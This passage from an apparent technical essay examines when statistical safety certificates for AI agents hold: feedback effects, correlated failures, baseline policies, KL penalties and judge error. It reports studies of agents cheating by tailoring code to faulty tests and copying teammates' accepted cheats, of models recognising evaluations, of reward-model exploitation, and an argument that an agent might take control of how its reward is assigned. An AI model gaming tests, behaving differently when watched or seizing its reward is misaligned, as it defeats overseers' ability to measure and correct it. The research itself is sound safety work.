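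Even a recent sample comes from the past, so a certificate based on it may not stay valid. The operator can test this by going through old records month by month, issuing the certificate that the data would have supported at the time, and checking it against the following month. If certificates failed 5% of the time, 59 successes in a row would happen slightly less than 5% of the time. Supporting a claim of δ = 0.05 with 95% confidence would therefore take 59 months without a failure, or almost five years. Weekly checks would take a little over a year, but would give no evidence about changes that happen once a decade.

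This check treats the months as independent draws from one stable process, so it still assumes stationarity over a longer period. That assumption may be reasonable for a refund agent with years of records that include website redesigns and waves of fraud, but there are no records to check for a kind of task that an agent has never done.

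## Whether agents change the conditions they were tested under

An agent causes some of the changes in its conditions. Its actions influence what people send it next, other agents read its output, and its memory fills up as it works. Records from before the new policy acted do not include these effects.

### When actions change later inputs

A bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a prediction performative because it changes the outcome it is about. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

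PR(θ) = E[loss of θ on Z], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A safety test on old records measures the new model's harm on D(θ₀), the distribution of data that arises when the old model, θ₀, is deployed. Deploying the new model can change that distribution, so the harm it causes in use can be very different from the harm measured in the test.

Suppose a refund agent does harm whenever it pays a fraudulent claim, and let a be the share of fraudulent claims that it pays. Fraudsters submit more claims when the agent is lenient, so fraudulent claims make up 1% + 20% × a of the total. The old policy pays 10% of fraudulent claims, so they make up 3% of the total. A new policy, designed to serve honest customers faster, pays 50%. Its harm rate estimated from the old policy's records is 3% × 50% = 1.5%, which is under a 2% limit. Once the new policy is running, fraudulent claims rise to 11% of the total and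 the harm rate to 5.5%.

Even with unlimited old data, the test would pass any policy that pays up to 67% of fraudulent claims, when only those that pay up to about 29% should pass. Anyone who knew the new mix of claims could correct the result, as they could for a demographic shift, but that mix depends on a policy that nobody has run yet.

The reinforcement learning test can handle some feedback. An insulin dose at breakfast affects blood sugar at lunch, and importance weighting accounts for this because the same history includes both meals. The guarantee fails when one history affects the next, as when a successful fraudster tells others what worked. Tests that run a language model on stored prompts miss even the feedback within a conversation, because stored prompts don't change in response to the model's answers.

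The usual response to shifting data is to retrain. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is already the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining would change nothing. They prove that repeated retraining reaches such a model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters, γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. For example, a navigation app might predict that a road will be empty, which leads drivers to fill it. The retrained app then predicts a jam, so drivers avoid the road and the cycle repeats.

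Neural networks generally lack the curvature that this theorem requires. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for any learning algorithm with sublinear regret, but a stable model can still be harmful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the highest possible performative risk. So an operator can find that retraining no longer changes the model and still not know whether the model's harm rate is acceptable.

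A high-confidence guarantee can survive feedback if the operator moves in small steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, consider a model with one adjustable threshold, such as the credit score that a bank requires. The operator starts from a setting that causes no loss at all, collects data there, and relaxes the threshold only as far as

(observed loss) + (sampling margin) + S × (size of the step) ≤ limit.

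S is an assumed limit on how much the losses can shift per unit change in the threshold. The operator then collects data at the new setting and repeats the calculation. Dividing δ among the steps makes the guarantee cover the whole sequence.

In the refund example, S would be just over 0.2. With plentiful data, the agent could go from paying no fraudulent claims to paying about 9.5%, then 17%, 22% and 25%, and approach 29% without breaking the 2% limit. The operator has to supply S from knowledge of the problem. That is feasible for a credit score, but a general agent has no single setting to adjust, and few people could say how strongly the world will react to the agent.

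In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) study a kind of feedback that is easier to correct, which they define in three steps.

1. Someone draws training data i.i.d., for example protein sequences with measured brightness.
2. The training data determine a new distribution of inputs. An engineer might train a model on the measurements and use it to propose brighter proteins.
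3. The next input comes from this new distribution, but the same laws of nature still determine its brightness.

This is called feedback covariate shift. The new inputs depend on the training data, and the model will tend to propose proteins whose brightness it overestimates. The correction is a form of importance weighting that also accounts for how the new distribution would have differed with other training data. The resulting ranges contain the true brightness with at least the chosen probability, for any sample size. Ordinary importance weights are enough if the engineer keeps some data out of training, as the safety test already does. The ranges widen as the proposed proteins get further from the training data.

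This repair works because the engineer chose both distributions and can calculate the weights. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) extends the approach to agents that act over many rounds, provided the environment is stationary and a safe policy exists. Neither method covers the refund agent, because nobody can calculate the probability that a fraudster will respond to a new policy.

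### When copies of a model fail together

One model that attempts 1,000 separately drawn tasks produces 1,000 independent histories. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks are worth much less, because copies of a model tend to fail on the same tasks. If n results have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. This number is the effective sample size. It can never exceed 1/ρ, however large n is.

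In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.70 between the errors of ten copies of a small Llama model answering two-option questions. The ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies to hardly more. Mixing model families lowered the correlation to about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Training on preferences, a common way to make models helpful and harmless, raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in another model with 8 billion parameters. At a correlation of 0.70, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks give about as much information as single attempts at 137 separate tasks.

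The loss is greater when something links all the histories, such as a shared record or a tool that every agent uses. The table shows roughly what happens to a certificate based on 1,000 histories with δ = 0.05, if the effective sample size replaces m in Hoeffding's margin. (This is a guide and not a proof, because Hoeffding's inequality requires independence.)

| Correlation between every pair | Effective sample size | Safety margin |
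|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.9 points |
| 0.001 | 500 | 5.5 points |
| 0.01 | 91 | 12.8 points |
| 0.1 | 10 | 39 points |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | over 100 points |

A policy with an observed harm rate of 1% passes a 5% limit only in the first row. A correlation of 0.001 would be very hard to detect, yet it is enough to make the policy fail.

Correlation can also mislead whoever scores the histories. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a language model write up to 32 reports on the same evidence and combined them as if they were independent. The calculated ranges contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% with 32. A developer who uses 32 copies of one judge model to score harm could become overconfident in the score for the same reason.

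In deployment, correlation between agents' failures changes how harm is spread over time. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 5% chance of doing harm on a given day. If they fail independently, about 50 do harm each day. If they always fail together, none do harm on most days, but all 1,000 do on about one day in twenty. Both cases average 50 a day, so a certificate for the average harm rate can't be used to distinguish them.

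### How cheating spread between agents

Agents that see one another's work can also pick up bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

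When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. When the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

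Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

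Suppose a developer had tested this model alone 4,000 times and found that it cheated in 7% of runs. Hoeffding's upper bound on its cheating rate would be 8.9%, so the model would pass a 10% limit. But the same model cheats in more than 90% of runs once it sees a teammate's cheat accepted.

The developer could test whole teams and count each team's run as one history. The histories would then be independent again, but far fewer. Twelve networks of 256 agents would count as 12 observations instead of 3,072, and the safety margin would be about 35 points.

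The 94% figure does not predict how ordinary teams would behave, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task had a fault that made honest success impossible. The effect also varied. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Still, the experiments show that a low rate of bad behaviour when agents are tested alone may not hold when they work in a team.

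### When the tested agent is no longer the one running

Vaid's agents changed their behaviour without any change to their weights, the numbers set in training. Many agents also store notes on past tasks, gain new tools or undergo further training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that accumulated memory alone can weaken an agent's safety training and lead it to exploit flaws in how users rate its work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this can happen. The agent saves runs that earned good feedback, retrieves them when a task looks similar, and repeats a strategy that worked only under the original conditions.

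An agent's memory can count as part of its policy, which then changes after every task. It can also count as part of the situation, in which case the policy stays the same but the agent faces situations that were absent from the test. The certificate doesn't cover the agent's later behaviour in either case.

Some agents go further and rewrite their own code or learning methods. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when such an agent can still learn reliably, meaning that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some amount of data is enough whatever its distribution. They consider every predictor the agent could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes, and measure the capacity of this family by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of data points that the family can label in every possible way. Their main theorem states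 that the agent can still learn reliably if and only if this dimension is finite.

Suppose an agent sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labels on d + 1 points, so with 1,000 data points, a polynomial of degree 999 fits even random labels perfectly. A perfect fit is then no evidence about new cases. Raising the degree never worsens the fit to existing data, so an agent that judges itself by fit may keep raising it. If the degree has no limit, no amount of data is enough to guarantee accuracy on new cases.

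The theorem is about an agent that keeps choosing new versions of itself, so a safety test can still certify a finished model of any size.

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent may adopt a change only if its error on separate validation data falls by a set margin and the new version belongs to a family whose capacity is under a cap. The designer must fix the family and the cap before seeing the validation data. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error. A single bound covers the whole family at once, so the failure probability stays at δ instead of growing to kδ over k changes.

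That bound is loose for large models. The margin grows roughly as √(K/n), where K is the cap and n is the number of validation examples. If K is a billion and n is a million, the margin is about 32, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The theorem also assumes i.i.d. data, meaning that the training and validation data come independently from one fixed distribution. Wang and colleagues say that changing or interactive data would require other tools. The negative half of the theorem still applies in those harder settings, since they include i.i.d. data as a special case, but the positive half does not. The rule for accepting changes also needs protection from the agent, a problem Wang and colleagues acknowledge they have not fully solved.

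No test can bound behaviour that appears only outside testing, so it matters how often models recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of three leading companies beat its predecessors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

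A score of 0.89 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.53 between the two sets of transcripts, far more than any useful harm limit could allow for. But many of the evaluations were standard benchmarks, which look little like ordinary requests, and a test built from real deployment histories would be harder to recognise. The scores also measure how well models can identify evaluations when asked, not whether they behave differently as a result.

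### What freezing and retesting restore

An operator can address much of this by stopping the agent from changing, which means freezing its weights, clearing its memory between tasks, keeping its tools the same, and repeating the safety test before every update. The policy in use is then the one that was tested, and the guarantee holds again for the test conditions.

Vaid's results support clearing agents' memory. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated.

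Retesting takes a lot of data. To keep the total failure probability at 0.05 over 50 updates, each test needs δ = 0.001. Under Hoeffding's inequality, that takes about 2.3 times as many histories per test as δ = 0.05. If every test uses fresh histories, the 50 tests together need about 115 times as many as a single test at δ = 0.05. The operator also gives up an agent that learns from its work, which may be much of the reason for using one.

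The people and other agents around a frozen agent can still change their behavior. Fraudsters can learn its habits, and the cheating in Vaid's networks spread between agents with fixed weights. To measure such reactions, the operator needs histories from the new policy in use, so some customers have to deal with it before the test is complete. A trial on 1% of customers would limit the damage, but fraudsters may not notice an agent that so few people use. The trial would then miss the rise in fraud that follows a full launch.

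## Whether there is a safe policy to start from

The safety test relies on a baseline policy as a source of data, a point of comparison and a fallback when the algorithm returns No Solution Found. One policy may not suit all three roles. A policy that tries many actions produces informative data but may do more harm. A very cautious policy is a safer fallback, but its data contain little evidence about other actions. The insulin experiment avoided this conflict because the existing treatment varied its settings at random.

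### Why long tasks defeat importance weighting

Importance weighting multiplies together one probability ratio for each step of a task. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the baseline to take the recorded action at each of 100 steps, the history's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range of the scores. With weights this large, it would take about 190 billion histories to match the 3.9-point margin that 1,000 unweighted histories gave.

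Inequalities that depend less on the largest weight help only when tasks are short. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy picks the first 80% of the time. Over 10 steps, it takes roughly 22 histories from the baseline to provide as much information as one from the new policy. Over 100 steps, it takes about 23 trillion. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) reports that, under some added assumptions, the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially with the length of the task.

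Some methods use smaller weights, for example by weighting each reward only by the steps before it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that these methods do not always reduce variance on tasks of fixed length, though it finds conditions under which the improvement is very large.

More data from the baseline also cannot reveal the harm from actions that the baseline never takes, such as bank transfers if the old refund agent could not make them. A developer can avoid weighting the baseline's data by running the new agent in a simulation, but then has to show that the simulation resembles the real world.

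### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Another approach lets the new policy differ from the baseline only where there is enough evidence. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, count how often each action appears in each situation. An action with fewer than N records keeps its baseline probability. The remaining probability goes to whichever of the other actions looks best in a model fitted to the data.

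For example, suppose the baseline picks A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the data contain only two uses of C. The new policy still picks C 20% of the time, and moves the other 80% to the better of A and B.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy performs at most ζ worse than the baseline, where

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √( (2/N) × ln(2SA2^S / δ) ) − (estimated improvement).

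V is the largest possible total reward, S the number of situations, A the number of actions, and γ the discount on future rewards. The first term is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), a common measure of how far ahead a policy plans. The data needed for a given ζ therefore grow with the square of that distance, not exponentially.

The bound is still very loose. One experiment used a grid of 25 squares with four actions, γ = 0.95 and a maximum reward of 1. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the bound's first term is about 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of each action in each square.

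The algorithm did much better in practice. Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times and averaged the results of the worst 1%. A standard algorithm scored badly even with large data sets, because it relied on actions that appeared in the data only once or twice. With baseline bootstrapping, even the worst 1% averaged about as well as the baseline or better, except that they did slightly worse when N was low and the data held only ten runs. One variant can also take poorly recorded actions less often than the baseline does. It has no guarantee, but it was usually safer and performed better.

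The algorithm needs the baseline's action probabilities, which are unknown if the baseline is a group of people. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates them from how often each action appears in the data. This adds an error term to the guarantee that shrinks only with more recorded runs, whatever the algorithm's settings. In a simulated helicopter task with 10,000 recorded steps, the new policy beat the true baseline in 99% of trials when the algorithm knew the baseline, and in 97% when a neural network estimated it. With 3,000 steps, these figures fell to 93% and 58%.

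A general agent almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one and the algorithm would copy the baseline. The helicopter experiments avoided this by counting nearby positions and speeds as partly the same. For an agent that reads email, someone would have to define which messages are similar enough to count together. Guarantees based on a mentor face the same difficulty.

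### Conformal Policy Control

Conformal Policy Control, the method by Prinster and colleagues, is the strongest current way to build on a baseline. A Seldonian algorithm accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole. This method blends the candidate, π, with a safe policy, π₀, and uses data to decide how far the blend may move towards the candidate. In situation s, the blend picks action u with probability proportional to

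min( π(u|s), β × π₀(u|s) ).

The number β caps the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the candidate. In the following example, action C causes harm half the time, and actions A and B cause harm 1% of the time.

| | Safe policy | β = 1 | β = 5 | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A | 90% | 50% | 22% | 10% |
| Picks B | 9% | 45% | 67% | 30% |
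| Picks C | 1% | 5% | 11% | 60% |
| Harm rate | 1.5% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 30.4% |

If the user's limit, τ, is 5%, the best cap is about 3.6. Nobody knows the harm rates in advance, so the method finds the cap through a four-step process called calibration.

1. Collect actions and harm scores from the safe policy.
2. Start with a β so small that the blend equals the safe policy.
3. Reweight the scores to estimate the blend's average harm. Include one imaginary result with the worst possible score, to stand for the next action.
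4. Raise β until the estimate exceeds τ, and keep the last value that passed.

The search starts from the safe end because harm does not always rise steadily with β.

To act, the agent draws an action from the candidate and accepts it with probability β × π₀/π, or always if that number is above 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. With β = 5, it accepts A and B every time and C about 8% of the time. This procedure, called rejection sampling, produces the right blend without listing all possible actions, which would be impossible for sentences or proteins.

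The guarantee is

(expected harm of the next action) ≤ τ + max(τ, B − τ) × ε,

where B is the worst possible score and ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one data point were different. If B = 1, τ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the expected harm is at most 6.9%. The theorem requires exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximate ones.

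In the first of their three main experiments, Prinster and colleagues removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of the remaining claims that were false was at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the competing methods. This experiment tested a related way of setting a threshold, not the blending of policies.

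In the second experiment, a program chose its own training examples from three data sets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. The method held forbidden choices to the 20% limit while prediction errors fell. In the third, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. With limits somewhat above 60%, the method kept violations under control and slightly improved the best designs, because the model wasted fewer attempts. These results show that the blending works, but limits of 20% or more are far above what anyone would accept for serious harm.

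The reasoning assumes that only the agent's choice of actions will differ between past and future. A footnote adds the condition "If we assume the environment is stationary," which does not hold for the refund agent. The method also assumes that the agent's actions do not change the mix of situations it faces. An operator could treat a whole 100-step task as one action, but capping the ratio for the task at 10 would then allow an average ratio of only about 1.02 per step.

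Unlike the Seldonian guarantee, this one limits average harm over all the data sets the operator might have drawn. Suppose τ is 5%. A method that returned a harmless policy nine times in ten and a policy with a 50% harm rate the tenth time would meet the limit on average but fail a Seldonian constraint with δ = 0.05. Conversely, a Seldonian algorithm could return a policy with a 5% harm rate 95% of the time and one that always does harm otherwise, for an average harm rate of 9.75%.

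Conformal Policy Control can also use a candidate that would fail a safety test, by limiting how often it takes its riskier actions. The method still needs a safe policy whose true harm is within τ. Prinster and colleagues point out that this can be an earlier deployment, a standard default or even random choice, if its risk is low enough. That condition is easy to meet when the harm is wasted laboratory tests, but when the harm is a catastrophe, someone would need to know that the baseline's risk is already tiny.

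### Whether closeness restrains a capable agent

Developers of language models commonly keep a model near its baseline by penalising its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from that baseline. The divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the new policy's actions, measured in nats, where π and π₀ are an action's probabilities under the new policy and the baseline. If the new policy always does something that the baseline would do once in 22,000 times, the divergence is about 10 nats.

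In language models, the baseline is usually a model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to a predictor of trusted people does not keep an agent close to the people themselves. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the predictor gives it a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that matches the predictor exactly has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

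The main argument is that an advanced agent with a flawed reward might get the most reward by taking control of how people assign it.

1. In a new situation, a careful predictor cannot rule out actions that the people would never take, so it gives them some probability.
2. It gives more probability to simple behaviour, because simple theories start with higher priors.
3. "Get as much reward as possible" is a simple rule.
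4. The agent can therefore wait for a new situation and then switch to this rule at a small, one-off cost in divergence.

As in the "saferous" puzzle, every theory of how the people behave has a twin that fits the data equally well. The twin makes the same predictions until some event E that is not in the data, then predicts that the people will maximise reward. If describing the twin takes k extra bits, the predictor gives the twins at least about 2⁻ᵏ of its probability, so a policy that switches to maximising reward after E diverges from the predictor by at most about k bits. More data help only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and that number falls extraordinarily slowly.

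Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward when a simulated student's replies sounded more positive. Over the whole conversation, it could diverge from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then also said nothing, which scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came early, and staying silent afterwards added little. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the original model's conversations over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

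Real teachers almost certainly respond with repeated silence in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its budget indicated. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect a predictor towards simple behaviour while using little of its budget. It does not show that the highest-reward behaviour is generally simple, and the theorem applies to an idealised predictor that no one can run.

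A cap on the probability ratio limits this danger better than a KL budget because it directly restricts how much more often the agent takes any action. But calibration on ordinary data may produce a high cap. With 1,000 harmless records and τ = 5%, the blend could take an action up to about 53 times as often as the safe policy. The chance of a disaster could then rise from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 420 and still be well within the 5% limit.

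Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor. It keeps a shortlist of plausible theories of how the trusted people act, chosen by the same rule as in the Bayesian guardrail, and gives each action the lowest probability that any theory on the list assigns. If the true theory is on the list, the predictor never overestimates how likely the people are to take an action, so an agent close to the predictor is at least as close to the people. Where the theories disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help.

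This fixes the weak point in the argument, but nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues also concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an agent surpasses people.

### When errors in the reward are extreme

Even a perfectly safe baseline may not protect against some kinds of error in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as true quality plus an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are much more common than an exponential curve would allow, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the baseline and no gain in quality.

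Suppose an error above t has probability 1/t³ under the baseline. The agent can gain about 10 units of reward by producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs, with a KL divergence from the baseline of about 0.15 nats. It can gain the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats by producing errors above a million in one output in 100,000. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, gaining this reward through errors above 1,000 would require a divergence of about 10 nats, and using larger errors would not reduce it.

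Tests of two open reward models mostly found light tails. Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that would fool the larger model, and the best result would have required 13 nats for a gain of less than 0.03. These results are reassuring, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. Their positive theorem requires not only light tails but also that the error be independent of true quality. They think real reward models break this second condition, which could explain why heavy training against a reward model often makes outputs worse.

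A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed problem but can create other problems. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one. The safety test usually scores harm between 0 and 1, so this result mainly concerns how an agent trains rather than how the test measures harm.

Later experiments suggest that a strong KL penalty can prevent cheating but also limit how much a model improves from training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model in training learned to exploit its grader in up to 49.8% of cases. A strong penalty stopped this completely, but the model's accuracy stayed within 3 points of its level before training. The paper's own method also suppressed the cheating, and it kept the gain in accuracy.

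*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses clean training runs as a reference to restrict the directions in which training may change a model. This delayed cheating on mathematics problems. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) replaces the penalty on individual words with one on a compressed representation of whole responses, to leave the model more freedom. None of these methods comes with a limit on the chance of harm. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some developers have dropped the KL penalty, and gives GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

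### Candidates for a general agent

| Baseline | Is it safe? | Does it cover new tasks? | Can it serve as a fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human conduct | Usually, on familiar work | Only tasks that people do | Yes, but slowly |
| The previous model | As far as its record shows | Only tasks it could do | Yes |
| The pretrained model | No | Only in a weak sense | No |
| Refusal | Usually, before work starts | Yes | Often, but not in the middle of a task |

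Companies have extensive records of people handling refunds or writing code, but the records do not show how likely those people were to take each possible action. An operator has to estimate these probabilities, which adds the error that Simão and colleagues describe. Cohen and colleagues require only that the people avoid the particular disasters in question, which is a reasonable assumption for many kinds of work. That assumption is less reassuring when an agent does in an hour what a whole department does in a year, since people may have avoided disaster partly because colleagues had time to catch their mistakes.

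The previous model is the most convenient starting policy. An operator can compute its action probabilities, has records of its behavior and can switch back to it at once. But developers build a new model largely to do things that the old one could not. If the old model lacked the skill to break into a server, the absence of break-ins in its records is no evidence about how a successor with that skill will behave. Harm can also accumulate across updates. If each update may raise the harm rate by half a percentage point, ten updates may raise it by five points. Comparing every update with the original model would prevent this, but the importance weights needed for that comparison become unusable as the models grow less alike.

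A pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, gives some probability to almost any output. Its probability ratios are therefore finite even for tasks it does badly, so it covers new tasks only in this weak sense. It also predicts scams and threats, because people write them. If it were used as a fallback, it would continue a customer's email instead of dealing with the complaint.

Refusal is a poor source of data because a policy that always refuses never tries anything else. Conformal Policy Control would cap the probability of every other action at zero, so the agent would refuse forever. Refusal is also too strict a baseline if it causes no recorded harm, since the new policy could then cause none either. Refusal is much more useful as a fallback. An operator could collect data with the previous model, set a fixed harm limit instead of comparing policies, and refuse the task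 if the new agent fails the test.

Refusal works well for a task that nobody has started. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable, and one that stops managing a patient's insulin has made a medical decision. Before relying on refusal, the operator has to know when the agent can safely stop and who will take over when it can't.

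## Whether undesirable behaviour can be stated and measured

Even with a stable environment and a safe baseline policy, the safety test still needs a measure of harm, g. Defenders say that to provide one, users only have to label past histories as good or bad. UMass adds that users could also label simulated histories, and that designers may one day let them describe bad behaviour in text, speech or conversation.

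Someone who reads a history looking for anything they object to can mark a harm they had never imagined, so the method doesn't require a complete list of harms in advance. It works only if the history shows the harm and the reader can recognise it.

### Three kinds of harm

People can recognise some harms after they happen. For example, a glucose meter shows low blood sugar, and a shop learns of a fraudulent refund when the real customer complains. The safety test can bound the rate of these harms as tightly as the data allow.

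Other harms are hard to judge even with the full record. A reader may miss a security flaw in a long program or a false step in a plausible proof. The crowdworkers in Safe RLHF often disagreed about safety. In these cases, the test bounds how often the person or program supplying the labels reports harm. Bounding the true rate of harm also requires knowing how often those labels are wrong.

Other harms go unmeasured because nobody thought to look for them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a trivial example. Several versions of ChatGPT began constantly mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward model for a "nerdy" persona, which happened to give higher scores to text about them. Nobody would have written a rule about goblins, and a person labelling one response at a time would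 have had no reason to object to any single response. The safety test gives no bound on such a harm because g does not measure it.

A harm can become measurable once someone finds an example of it, because researchers can then test for similar failures. Anthropic makes this case for its studies of agents that altered records or hid changes to code.

### Why held-out data do not reveal a faulty measure

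Running the safety test on held-out data does not correct an error in the score, because the same score applies to both the training and test data.

Let h be the true harm of a response and e the cost model's error, so that C = h + e. Then

E[h] = E[C] − E[e].

More test data give a tighter bound on E[C] but no information about E[e]. If training has produced a style of response whose cost the cost model underestimates, the model will underestimate it just as much on new prompts.

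Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model to train the candidate, to run the safety test, and to check whether the 30 finished models were safe, so an error in the cost model could not have shown up as a failure in any of those trials.

Their helpfulness comparisons give some indication of how large the problem may be. When both Qwen2.5-3B models gave safe responses, the reward model used in training preferred the HC-RLHF response 92% of the time. A language model that had no part in the training preferred it in 66% of the helpfulness comparisons that were not ties. For Llama 3.2-3B, the figures were 70% and 65%. The two judges saw different sets of prompts, so the gap for Qwen is only suggestive.

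### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If the judge's error rates are known, a standard formula corrects for them. Let θ be the true harm rate and p the rate that the judge reports. Let q₁ be the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and q₀ the share of harmless outputs that it passes. Then

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula, which dates from 1978, to language models that judge other models.

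Suppose a judge misses 30% of harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one. A certified harm rate of 1% then means a true rate of up to 1% / 0.7, or about 1.4%. If the judge also flags 0.5% of harmless outputs, a reported rate of 1% means a true rate of about 0.7%, so ignoring false alarms is the cautious choice.

The correction is much less useful with a weak judge. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when its denominator is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored a commercial transaction agent and caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If a judge never flags a certain defect, the measured rate is zero whether the defect is absent or present in every conversation.

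Training that lowers the judge's score creates a more serious problem. Suppose the judge flags all obvious harm but no subtle harm. The last column of the table applies the correction that was accurate before training.

| | Obvious harm | Subtle harm | True rate | Judged rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7% | 3% | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| After training, subtle harm unchanged | 1% | 3% | 4% | 1% | 1.4% |
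| After training, subtle harm increased | 1% | 9% | 10% | 1% | 1.4% |

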